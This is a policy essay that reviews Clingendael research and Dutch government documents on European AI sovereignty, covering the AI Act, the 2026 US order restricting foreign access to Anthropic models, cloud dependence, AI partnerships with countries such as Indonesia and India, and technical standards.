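The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It took effect in August 2024 and applies in stages, with rules for general-purpose models following a year later. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. Gomes and colleagues expect this threshold to become useless soon, because more efficient methods let developers build equally powerful models with less computing. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that ability does not simply rise with computing power.

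They nevertheless want governments to oppose any pause in applying the Act. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had called for a pause in 2025, as had 45 European companies and the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson.

These two positions are compatible, because the threshold is a small part of the law. Most of the Act classifies AI by its use. A system that screens job applicants, for example, has to meet strict requirements however little computing went into it. The authors also note that a company above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and that the European Commission can designate a model below it. "Useless" is therefore too strong. A more serious problem is that as the threshold ages, more depends on the Commission finding dangerous models one by one, and the authors propose no replacement for the threshold.

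They also leave the best argument for a pause unanswered. Kristersson objected that companies needed common standards to comply, and that these did not yet exist. The authors write that implementation will decide whether the EU's digital laws succeed, but that could equally be a reason to wait for the standards. Later in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the standards were not ready. The authors' case for the Act as a whole still holds, but they needed to show why the rules should be enforced on schedule even if they were still unclear.

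### What the report recommends

The first recommendation is to restrict and license dual-use autonomous machines, such as advanced drones and humanoid robots, before criminals and terrorists get them. Owners would have to register their machines, manufacturers would have a duty of care, and software would keep drones out of forbidden areas. Licensing would reduce careless use and help the police trace a machine. It would do less to prevent the attack on Rotterdam in the story, since people who plan such an attack do not apply for licences, and the drones they use carry a type of firework that is already illegal.

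A related proposal is for independent inspectors to certify software updates for any machine that can move by itself. A single malicious update could turn thousands of robots or cars into weapons at once. Certification is probably the most practical item on the list, because governments already inspect cars and food. It would delay updates, including those that repair security flaws, so inspectors would need a fast procedure for urgent repairs.

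The authors also want a right to deal with a human being, whether a judge, a warehouse manager or a supermarket cashier. A defendant needs a judge who can explain a decision and answer for it. A shopper who prefers a cashier has a weaker claim, though some older or disabled customers may be unable to shop without one. The authors do not discuss who would pay, and elsewhere in the report they expect ageing societies to need automation.

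They suggest a minister of digital affairs under the prime minister's office to coordinate all this, with one or two officials from every other ministry. The minister would try to anticipate new risks and publish a yearly report on computing capacity, skills and safety incidents. Events in June 2026 gave this idea some support. The Dutch economics ministry drafted one set of answers to parliament about American AI, and its state secretary later gave another on behalf of the foreign minister as well.

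### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone and restored them on 1 July. The government reportedly feared that users could get around the safeguards and misuse the models, particularly for cyberattacks, according to IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*

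This is the closest real test of the dependence scenario, and it confirms its premise that Washington can cut Europe off. State secretary Aerdts (2026) acknowledged to the Dutch parliament that users had lost access purely because of a domestic American decision, with no European say or right of appeal. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that politicians as far apart politically as Gabriel Attal in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined calls for European AI.

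The rest of the scenario did not happen. In it, Trump threatens Europe to extract concessions, whereas the real order cited national security and applied to all foreigners. The damage was also limited. In a note of 29 June, *Beantwoording vragen Volt over AI* (2026), the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat judged the direct effect on competitiveness to be small for the time being. One likely reason is that the models had been public for only a few days, so few organisations could have come to rely on them. Losing a model that hospitals or banks had used for years would be much worse.

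The US government has a commercial reason not to repeat its embargo on Anthropic's latest models, because it wants other countries to build on American AI. Kerry argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that the embargo undercut that goal. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes it as a signal to foreign governments not to build their future on American AI. But the administration already had this export policy when it imposed the embargo, so the policy is not a reliable safeguard against another one.

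Okano-Heijmans commented on the episode in the Dutch business newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* on 16 June, in an article headlined (in translation) "After US intervention at Anthropic: 'Make sure you can always switch to another AI model'". The headline does not attribute the quotation, but Clingendael lists the article among her media appearances, and the advice is close to her 2023 recommendation to keep a back-up in every layer of technology.

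This advice is good, and following it is much cheaper than building a European rival. The University of Amsterdam (UvA) had already applied it by March 2026. UvA's *From now on* (2026) describes a chat service that lets students choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, and an open-source option. It says this choice contributes to digital autonomy.

The protection an organisation gets from switching AI models depends on what it switches to. Moving from Anthropic to OpenAI helps if only one of the companies has a problem, but not if the US government restricts every advanced American model. To guard against that, an organisation needs a European model or an open one running on computers it controls. Many of the best open models are Chinese. The Chinese government cannot switch off a downloaded copy, but Gomes and colleagues warn that foreign models may contain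 hidden vulnerabilities and biases. Switching is also harder for agents than for chatbots, because a company has to retest whether the new model handles its data and software safely.

### Cloud sovereignty

An open model needs a data centre to run in, and most organisations rent that capacity from cloud providers. Gomes and Okano-Heijmans published a brief on the subject, *Too late to act?*, in March 2024, and Okano-Heijmans presented its main points to a committee of the Dutch parliament the following month. She told the committee that a few American companies had 70 to 80% of the European cloud market and that the American government might gain access to the data they stored (Okano-Heijmans, 2024, *The Netherlands and the EU*).

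She asked the government to decide which data must stay in European hands, and suggested court files, medical records and the trade secrets of advanced technology companies. Public bodies should then use their buying power, as the Pentagon did in 2022 when it awarded a nine-billion-dollar contract to four American providers. She thought it was too late for Europe to copy Amazon or Microsoft, but European companies could combine their services into one package, which she compared to the Dutch department store De Bijenkorf. She admitted that European providers were neither the cheapest nor the easiest choice, and that such a package was unlikely without the government.

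American companies have since begun to sell "sovereign clouds" designed to meet European concerns. Clingendael's *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026), a later report from her programme, calls this "digital sovereignty washing" because it leaves the provider open to pressure from the American government. The report describes three alternatives:

- An organisation can run open-source software on its own machines, which gives it the most control.
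- It can have a European provider manage open-source software, and keep the option of leaving.
- It can buy closed software from a European company, which the report calls "sovereignty for now" because some dependence remains.

The first option requires skilled staff that a small municipality may not have, so the second will probably suit more public bodies. In 2024 Okano-Heijmans called public institutions' move to the cloud the last opportunity to keep control of vital infrastructure. The 2026 report describes Dutch universities and municipalities that are building alternatives, which suggests that the opportunity has lasted longer than she expected, though switching becomes more expensive with every year of waiting.

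### Whether the Netherlands has to lead

Okano-Heijmans and Gomes go further in an op-ed whose title translates as "To keep the Netherlands safe, we must lead in AI". If leading means building the most capable models, Europe is unlikely to manage it soon. Ginis, Algaba and Verbeken, three professors at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, responded to the June order by arguing that Europe cannot produce its own version of Mythos overnight. The brief on ChatGPT also advised against competing on all fronts.

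Leading in a few niches is more realistic, and the 2025 report recommends it for farming, health and education technology. It would bring income and expertise but do little to stop another order like the one in June, because the United States can manage without Dutch greenhouse software far more easily than without ASML's machines. The report's proposals for computing capacity, European cloud services and models that organisations can run themselves are more useful for security. Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026) presents cooperation with other countries as a way to avoid undesirable dependencies, and this could complement those measures.

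Gomes and colleagues want Dutch spending on research and development to rise from 2.23% of GDP in 2023 to at least 3%. The EU has a fund of 20 billion euros for up to five large European AI computing centres. In March 2026 the Dutch government wrote that its budget had no room for the commitment needed to compete for one. After the June order, members of the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked the government to reconsider.

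## Technology diplomacy, AI partnerships and the Indo-Pacific

Okano-Heijmans's answer to dependence combines building more technology at home with technology diplomacy. Technology diplomacy is foreign policy about technology, including partnerships, standards and dealings with technology companies. For example, a government might negotiate with Japan over rules for moving data abroad. The term does not cover the use of digital tools in diplomacy, such as an embassy summarising the local news with a chatbot.

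### Digital connectivity and Global Gateway

In *How to strengthen Europe's agenda on digital connectivity*, Okano-Heijmans (2019) divided digital connectivity into telecommunications infrastructure, the businesses that run on it and the rules for both. She also identified a strategic side to each part. Networks raise security questions, successful companies help their home country compete in AI, and governments compete to set the rules for data.

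She argued that the EU concentrated on rules, mostly for its own market, and neglected the rest. Its 2018 strategy for connecting Europe and Asia had only a short paragraph on digital matters. China did nearly the opposite through its Digital Silk Road, under which Huawei built cables and 5G networks while Alibaba and Tencent brought online shopping and payments. By her account, every South-East Asian start-up worth more than a billion dollars had a Chinese technology company among its investors.

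Global Gateway is the EU's programme for investing in infrastructure, including digital infrastructure, in partner countries. The European Commission launched it in December 2021, aiming to raise 300 billion euros by 2027. Institut Montaigne's *Global Gateway* (2022), an interview with Okano-Heijmans, introduces the programme as a joint effort by the EU and its member states in a field where China's Belt and Road Initiative was already active. In a brief on Africa, Okano-Heijmans and Dekker wrote that Global Gateway projects had to respond to real needs.

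Three years later, Global Gateway had still achieved little in the digital field. In *Connecting the Dots*, Gomes and Okano-Heijmans (2025) counted six digital projects among its 46 flagships for 2025, all of them hard infrastructure. Philips sat on the programme's business advisory group but was not involved in any of the announced projects. Officials in partner countries were largely unaware of Global Gateway, and European embassy staff seemed to use the name rarely. Gomes and Okano-Heijmans wanted member states to add sector-specific applications, which a single country can deliver faster than a submarine cable.

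They compared three countries that the Dutch government considers preferred partners. All three wanted help with cybersecurity, farming, health care and education, but their relations with China differed:

- Indonesia buys largely on price. It wanted mobile coverage quickly and regularly chose Chinese network equipment, although it acknowledged the security risks.
- South Africa sees virtually no limits to digital cooperation with China. The authors suggested concrete offers that would help it serve its population without depending on a single supplier.
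- India is trying to reduce its digital ties with China and sells digital systems of its own abroad. The authors advised Europe to treat it as an equal partner, and accepted that it would sometimes be a competitor.

### Japan, India and the wider region

Okano-Heijmans's *Promoting open and inclusive connectivity* gives several reasons for Europe's interest in the Indo-Pacific, including the shift of power towards the region, the growth of the Digital Silk Road and the technology conflict between the United States and China. Many Indo-Pacific governments face the same choice as Europe between cheap equipment and security.

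Japan has faced that choice for longer. In *Navigating the US-China Trade-Tech Stand-Off*, Okano-Heijmans (2019) noted that the trade war and the related slowdown had hurt profits at half of Japanese companies, although machinery makers had gained from the shift in trade. Japan cooperated with China on some infrastructure while trying to keep it from dominating the region and high technology. Japan also accepted, more than EU countries did, that it needed to work with the United States. Okano-Heijmans expected the 2020 American election to change little in the confrontation with China. She was right, as the Biden administration later restricted chip exports.

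The EU also works with Japan on writing rules. It joined Japan's initiative for "data free flow with trust", which aims to let data cross borders when there are safeguards for security and intellectual property. Factories and hospitals could then share data abroad with less fear of theft. In a later brief on EU-Japan digital cooperation, Okano-Heijmans wanted the two to work together in third countries as well, so that more governments would adopt similar rules.

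Her view of India has changed more. In 2019 she grouped it with China and Russia as countries that link data rules to political and social control and would see little benefit in cooperation. By 2025 she regarded it as one of Europe's most promising partners, mainly because it wanted to depend less on China. That is a good reason to sell India cybersecurity tools or invest in its chip industry, but it does less to answer her earlier objection about how India governs data. Neither *Connecting the Dots* nor her 2026 brief on AI partnerships returns to that objection.

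### Trusted AI partnerships

*AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World* (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026), a brief written for the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, applies the same approach to AI. It proposes "trusted AI partnerships", in which European countries cooperate with others on AI tools, infrastructure, skills and governance to give those countries an alternative to American and Chinese systems. In 2019 Okano-Heijmans still counted the United States among the like-minded countries with which Europe should coordinate its investments.

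The brief argues that AI models embody the values and political priorities of their creators. Chinese rules require generated content to reflect "socialist core values". In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 seeks to keep the federal government from using "woke" AI, including models whose output embraces diversity, equity and inclusion. The Chinese example is stronger, because the American order covers only the government's own use of AI. Neither example shows what answers a user in Jakarta would get, and the brief includes no tests of the models' answers. It also cites President Trump's order of February 2026 that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models, which suggests that an American company's priorities can differ from its government's.

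Values can also enter a model through its training data. *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026) describes Danish efforts to build Danish-language models because the leading models learn mainly from English and American texts, which carry American norms. Training data is a more convincing explanation for a model's values than government orders, but this explanation applies to European models too.

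A partnership can combine six components, depending on what the partner needs.

| Component | What Europe would provide | Dutch contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Talent exchange and capacity building | Training, joint research, visas for students and engineers | AI research units in Delft and Amsterdam |
| Governance, regulation and auditing | Help with writing rules and checking algorithms | A public register of algorithms used by government |
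| Sectoral AI applications | Tools for farming, health care, education and cybersecurity | Companies already strong in these sectors |
| AI infrastructure | Investment in data centres, chips, cloud services and energy | Data centres, computing capacity, networks and cables |
| Critical resources | Investment in mining and processing, which also diversifies Europe's supplies | Finance and technology transfer |
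| Human-centred approach | Transparency, user control and freedom to change supplier | A government preference for open-source software, though slow to take effect |

The authors propose separate tracks for technologically advanced and developing partners. Europe would work with advanced countries such as Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada to develop technology and agree on a common approach to governing AI. It would offer developing countries alternatives to the dominant models and help with regulation and auditing. The authors put India and Brazil on both tracks. This is reasonable because both countries have strong technology companies and large poor populations, but it means the tracks are better understood as types of cooperation than as groups of countries.

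### The six steps in Indonesia

The brief sets out six steps for turning this into policy. A hypothetical Dutch program that decides when greenhouse crops need water can illustrate them, though the brief itself does not apply the steps to a single product.

1. The Netherlands identifies its own strengths. Greenhouse technology is an obvious one.
2. It selects partner countries. Indonesia is already a priority in Dutch trade and aid policy.
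3. It assesses what the partner needs. The authors found demand for farming technology and cybersecurity in all six countries they considered, including Indonesia. They looked at whole sectors, so someone would still have to find out which farmers want this program. A smallholder growing rice may have no use for it.
4. It maps competing offers. Here it would compare the program's price and features with those of Chinese and American products.
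5. It pairs its capabilities with the partner's needs. An Indonesian university might adapt the program to local crops, with Global Gateway paying for a trial and for training.
6. It keeps the offer up to date. If growers abandon the program once the subsidy ends, the Netherlands changes it or tries something else.

Cybersecurity might be easier to sell, because Indonesia already recognises the risks of its Chinese network equipment. But a Dutch product would have to work with that equipment, and Indonesia would have to trust another foreign supplier with sensitive information.

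The fourth step would show whether anyone is likely to buy, but it needs the most work. The March brief explores the Dutch side of most of the steps but leaves out competing offers, and *Connecting the Dots* mainly considers China.

### Can Europe offer an alternative?

Europe would be offering alternatives while relying on foreign suppliers for much of its own AI, a dependence the Dutch government acknowledged in its international AI strategy of July 2026, *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie*. Okano-Heijmans and her co-authors expect Europe to provide meaningful alternatives only "in due time", and they propose relying mainly on open-source models and European models such as Mistral's. This approach is reasonable for a farming tool, which rarely needs the most capable model, but weaker for cybersecurity, where attackers may have better models than defenders.

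A useful European application may still depend on American technology. If a Dutch company had sold an Indonesian hospital a service that ran only on Anthropic's Fable 5, the hospital would have lost that service in June 2026, when the model became unavailable to everyone. Partners that promise less dependence should therefore tell the buyer which foreign models, chips and cloud services a product needs, and what happens if one of them becomes unavailable.

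#### Price and coordination

Okano-Heijmans's own research gives good reason to doubt that partners will pay more for European products. In Indonesia, price outweighed a security risk that the government acknowledged. She and Gomes therefore recommended focusing not on large networks but on applications for health care and education, where local officials wanted to engage. This avoids the field where Chinese companies are hardest to undercut, but interested officials may not be willing to pay. Because free Chinese models are also available, a European supplier would have to compete on local adaptation, training and support.

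Public money could lower the price, but *Financing inclusive digital transformation under the EU Global Gateway*, a paper by the Europe-Africa think tank ECDPM, finds that the EU has struggled to mobilise large digital investments through the programme. By contrast, *The European toolbox on international digital connectivity* (Karaki, Muscat and Teevan, 2026) describes swift progress on digital partnerships and dialogues at EU level. Such agreements suit advanced partners, who can pay for their own projects, better than countries that need finance.

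Heijmans and colleagues also want each EU country to specialise, so that together they can offer a "menu" of products. That makes sense for small countries, but nobody has the authority to tell a government to stop promoting its own companies. The brief lists nine Dutch niches, from logistics to financial technology, which shows how difficult it is to choose. In *From Team Nationals to Team Europe for digital connectivity*, Teevan, Muscat and Karaki (2026) identify aligning national offers as a key challenge.

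#### Exporting European values

The authors criticise the spread of American and Chinese values through AI, but propose to promote European principles, including the approach of the EU's AI Act. They defend this by arguing that partners would receive tools they can adjust to their own priorities, from suppliers they can leave. This is an advantage over a closed system, but it comes from openness, which is not specifically European. A Chinese open model can offer much of the same freedom.

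The objection is stronger when Europe wants something in return. Utrecht University's *Global Gateway* (2024) asks whether the programme is neo-colonialism or fair partnership, and considers it uncertain whether the programme will be fair. The component on critical resources raises the same question, because a country that exports only ore misses most of the income from processing it. The March brief partly addresses this by recommending processing agreements and citing Japan's plan to help Malaysia refine rare earths.

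It is harder to decide what to do when a partner does not share the values. The brief matches six countries, including Egypt and Vietnam, with Dutch cybersecurity tools. In 2019, Okano-Heijmans wrote that China's restrictive approach to the internet was already successful in Vietnam. A government can also use software that monitors a network for attackers to monitor its critics. The brief recommends human rights assessments as part of Europe's expertise, but does not specify when a bad result should stop a sale.

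### Lessons from four AI strategies

*Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (April 2026), also written for the foreign ministry, looks at what the Netherlands could learn from other governments. The table lists the paper's main judgements.

| Country | Approach | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Few AI rules and close ties with American companies | Research on AI safety and auditing | Risks to data privacy and sovereignty; retreat from international agreements |
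| Denmark | AI in public services, in line with Danish values | Responsible use and Danish-language models | Limited international presence and little strategy for private companies |
| France | Funding for a wide range of research and companies | Start-ups such as Mistral, and international summits | No central structure for governing AI |
| Singapore | Investment in a few chosen sectors | Testing tools, training and international work on safety | Heavy reliance on private initiatives |

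Okano-Heijmans and colleagues find Singapore the most useful model because it is also small and has to choose. It concentrates on manufacturing, finance, logistics and biomedical science, and its AI Verify Foundation publishes tools that companies anywhere can use to test their AI systems. Such tools are themselves a form of technology diplomacy, since they spread a country's methods without requiring anyone to buy its models.

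Denmark was the first country to appoint an ambassador to Silicon Valley, initially to build commercial networks. As regulation and sovereignty came to dominate its relationship with technology companies, Denmark reduced its presence to make room for an EU operation. A small country can start the conversation, but companies have more reason to listen to the EU because it represents the whole European market.

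The report also briefly discusses the control of AI systems, which the 2025 scenarios left out. It describes British research on control and alignment (whether systems reliably act as intended) and recommends that Dutch research address meaningful human control.

The comparison is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence of what works. The authors say that most of the policies are too new to evaluate. They still score each country on four themes, based on their own analysis and meetings with experts, but do not publish their scoring criteria. They also warn against copying the enormous general investments of the AI race. That fits their preference for niches, but it means the March proposal depends on others to build the general models that Europe would offer.

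### Technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers, such as a phone and a mobile network, work together. Companies whose technology matches the standard have an advantage, while others may have to redesign their products. Gomes, Okano-Heijmans and colleagues (2025), in *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics*, argue that China has treated setting standards as part of its industrial and foreign policy since 2018, while Europe mostly reacts. The Dutch foreign ministry funded their report through a research network on China.

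China supports companies that take part in standards bodies, seeks leading positions on committees and arrives with complete proposals. Dutch experts often do standards work alongside another job. They attend and vote but have little time for drafting, where they could have the most influence. The EU's high-level forum on standards should meet twice a year but did not meet in 2024.

The report's telecommunications cases are less alarming than its argument, because they are good evidence that China has learned how to compete but not that it is winning. In 2019 Huawei led a proposal for a new internet protocol at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Critics feared it would make the internet less open, and the proposal stalled because it lacked technical detail and met political resistance. Clingendael's *Standardisation in practice*, the chapter with these cases, treats the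 attempt as a wake-up call because Chinese companies and state institutes had coordinated so closely. An earlier Chinese standard for 3G phones won formal approval but did not catch on worldwide.

The Clingendael report recommends joining standards work before a committee starts drafting, paying experts to take part, and coordinating with Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and India. Its final chapter, *Blueprint for action*, gives such promotion and partnership priority over sanctions and export controls, which it says may have limited or unintended effects. The report also recommends including standards in Global Gateway projects. A country that buys a complete network usually accepts the standards that come with it, so Europe has little chance to influence them after the sale.

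### The Dutch government's strategy

The Dutch government (2026) sent its international AI strategy to parliament on 3 July, less than four months after the March brief. Much of the strategy matches what Okano-Heijmans and her colleagues had recommended. The government plans partnerships inside and outside Europe, export support for sectors such as farming and logistics, and more AI expertise at its embassies. It wants to share its algorithm register as an example and take a more active part in setting standards. It considers full independence in AI neither feasible nor desirable, and prefers to reduce risky dependencies and invest where the Netherlands can be indispensable.

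The overlap suggests that the research was useful to the ministry, but it does not show which of the strategy's ideas came from the research. The Dutch government had already announced the strategy in its response to a 2025 report by its Advisory Council on International Affairs, and other advisers had recommended similar priorities.

The strategy goes further on safety than the briefs do. The government will explore whether to set up a Dutch AI safety institute, and wants to discuss international oversight of powerful computing infrastructure with like-minded countries. It also seeks secure access to the most advanced models, including foreign ones where Europe has no equivalent. This responds to dependence sooner than waiting for European alternatives would, but access still relies on the goodwill of the supplier's government.

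It is less specific about partnerships than Heijmans and colleagues. It does not mention Global Gateway, which they had recommended as a ready-made platform, and gives no budget. The government promises to weigh economic, security and rule-of-law interests together when it chooses partners, but it does not say which should take priority when they conflict, and it has not yet named the countries it wants to work with first.
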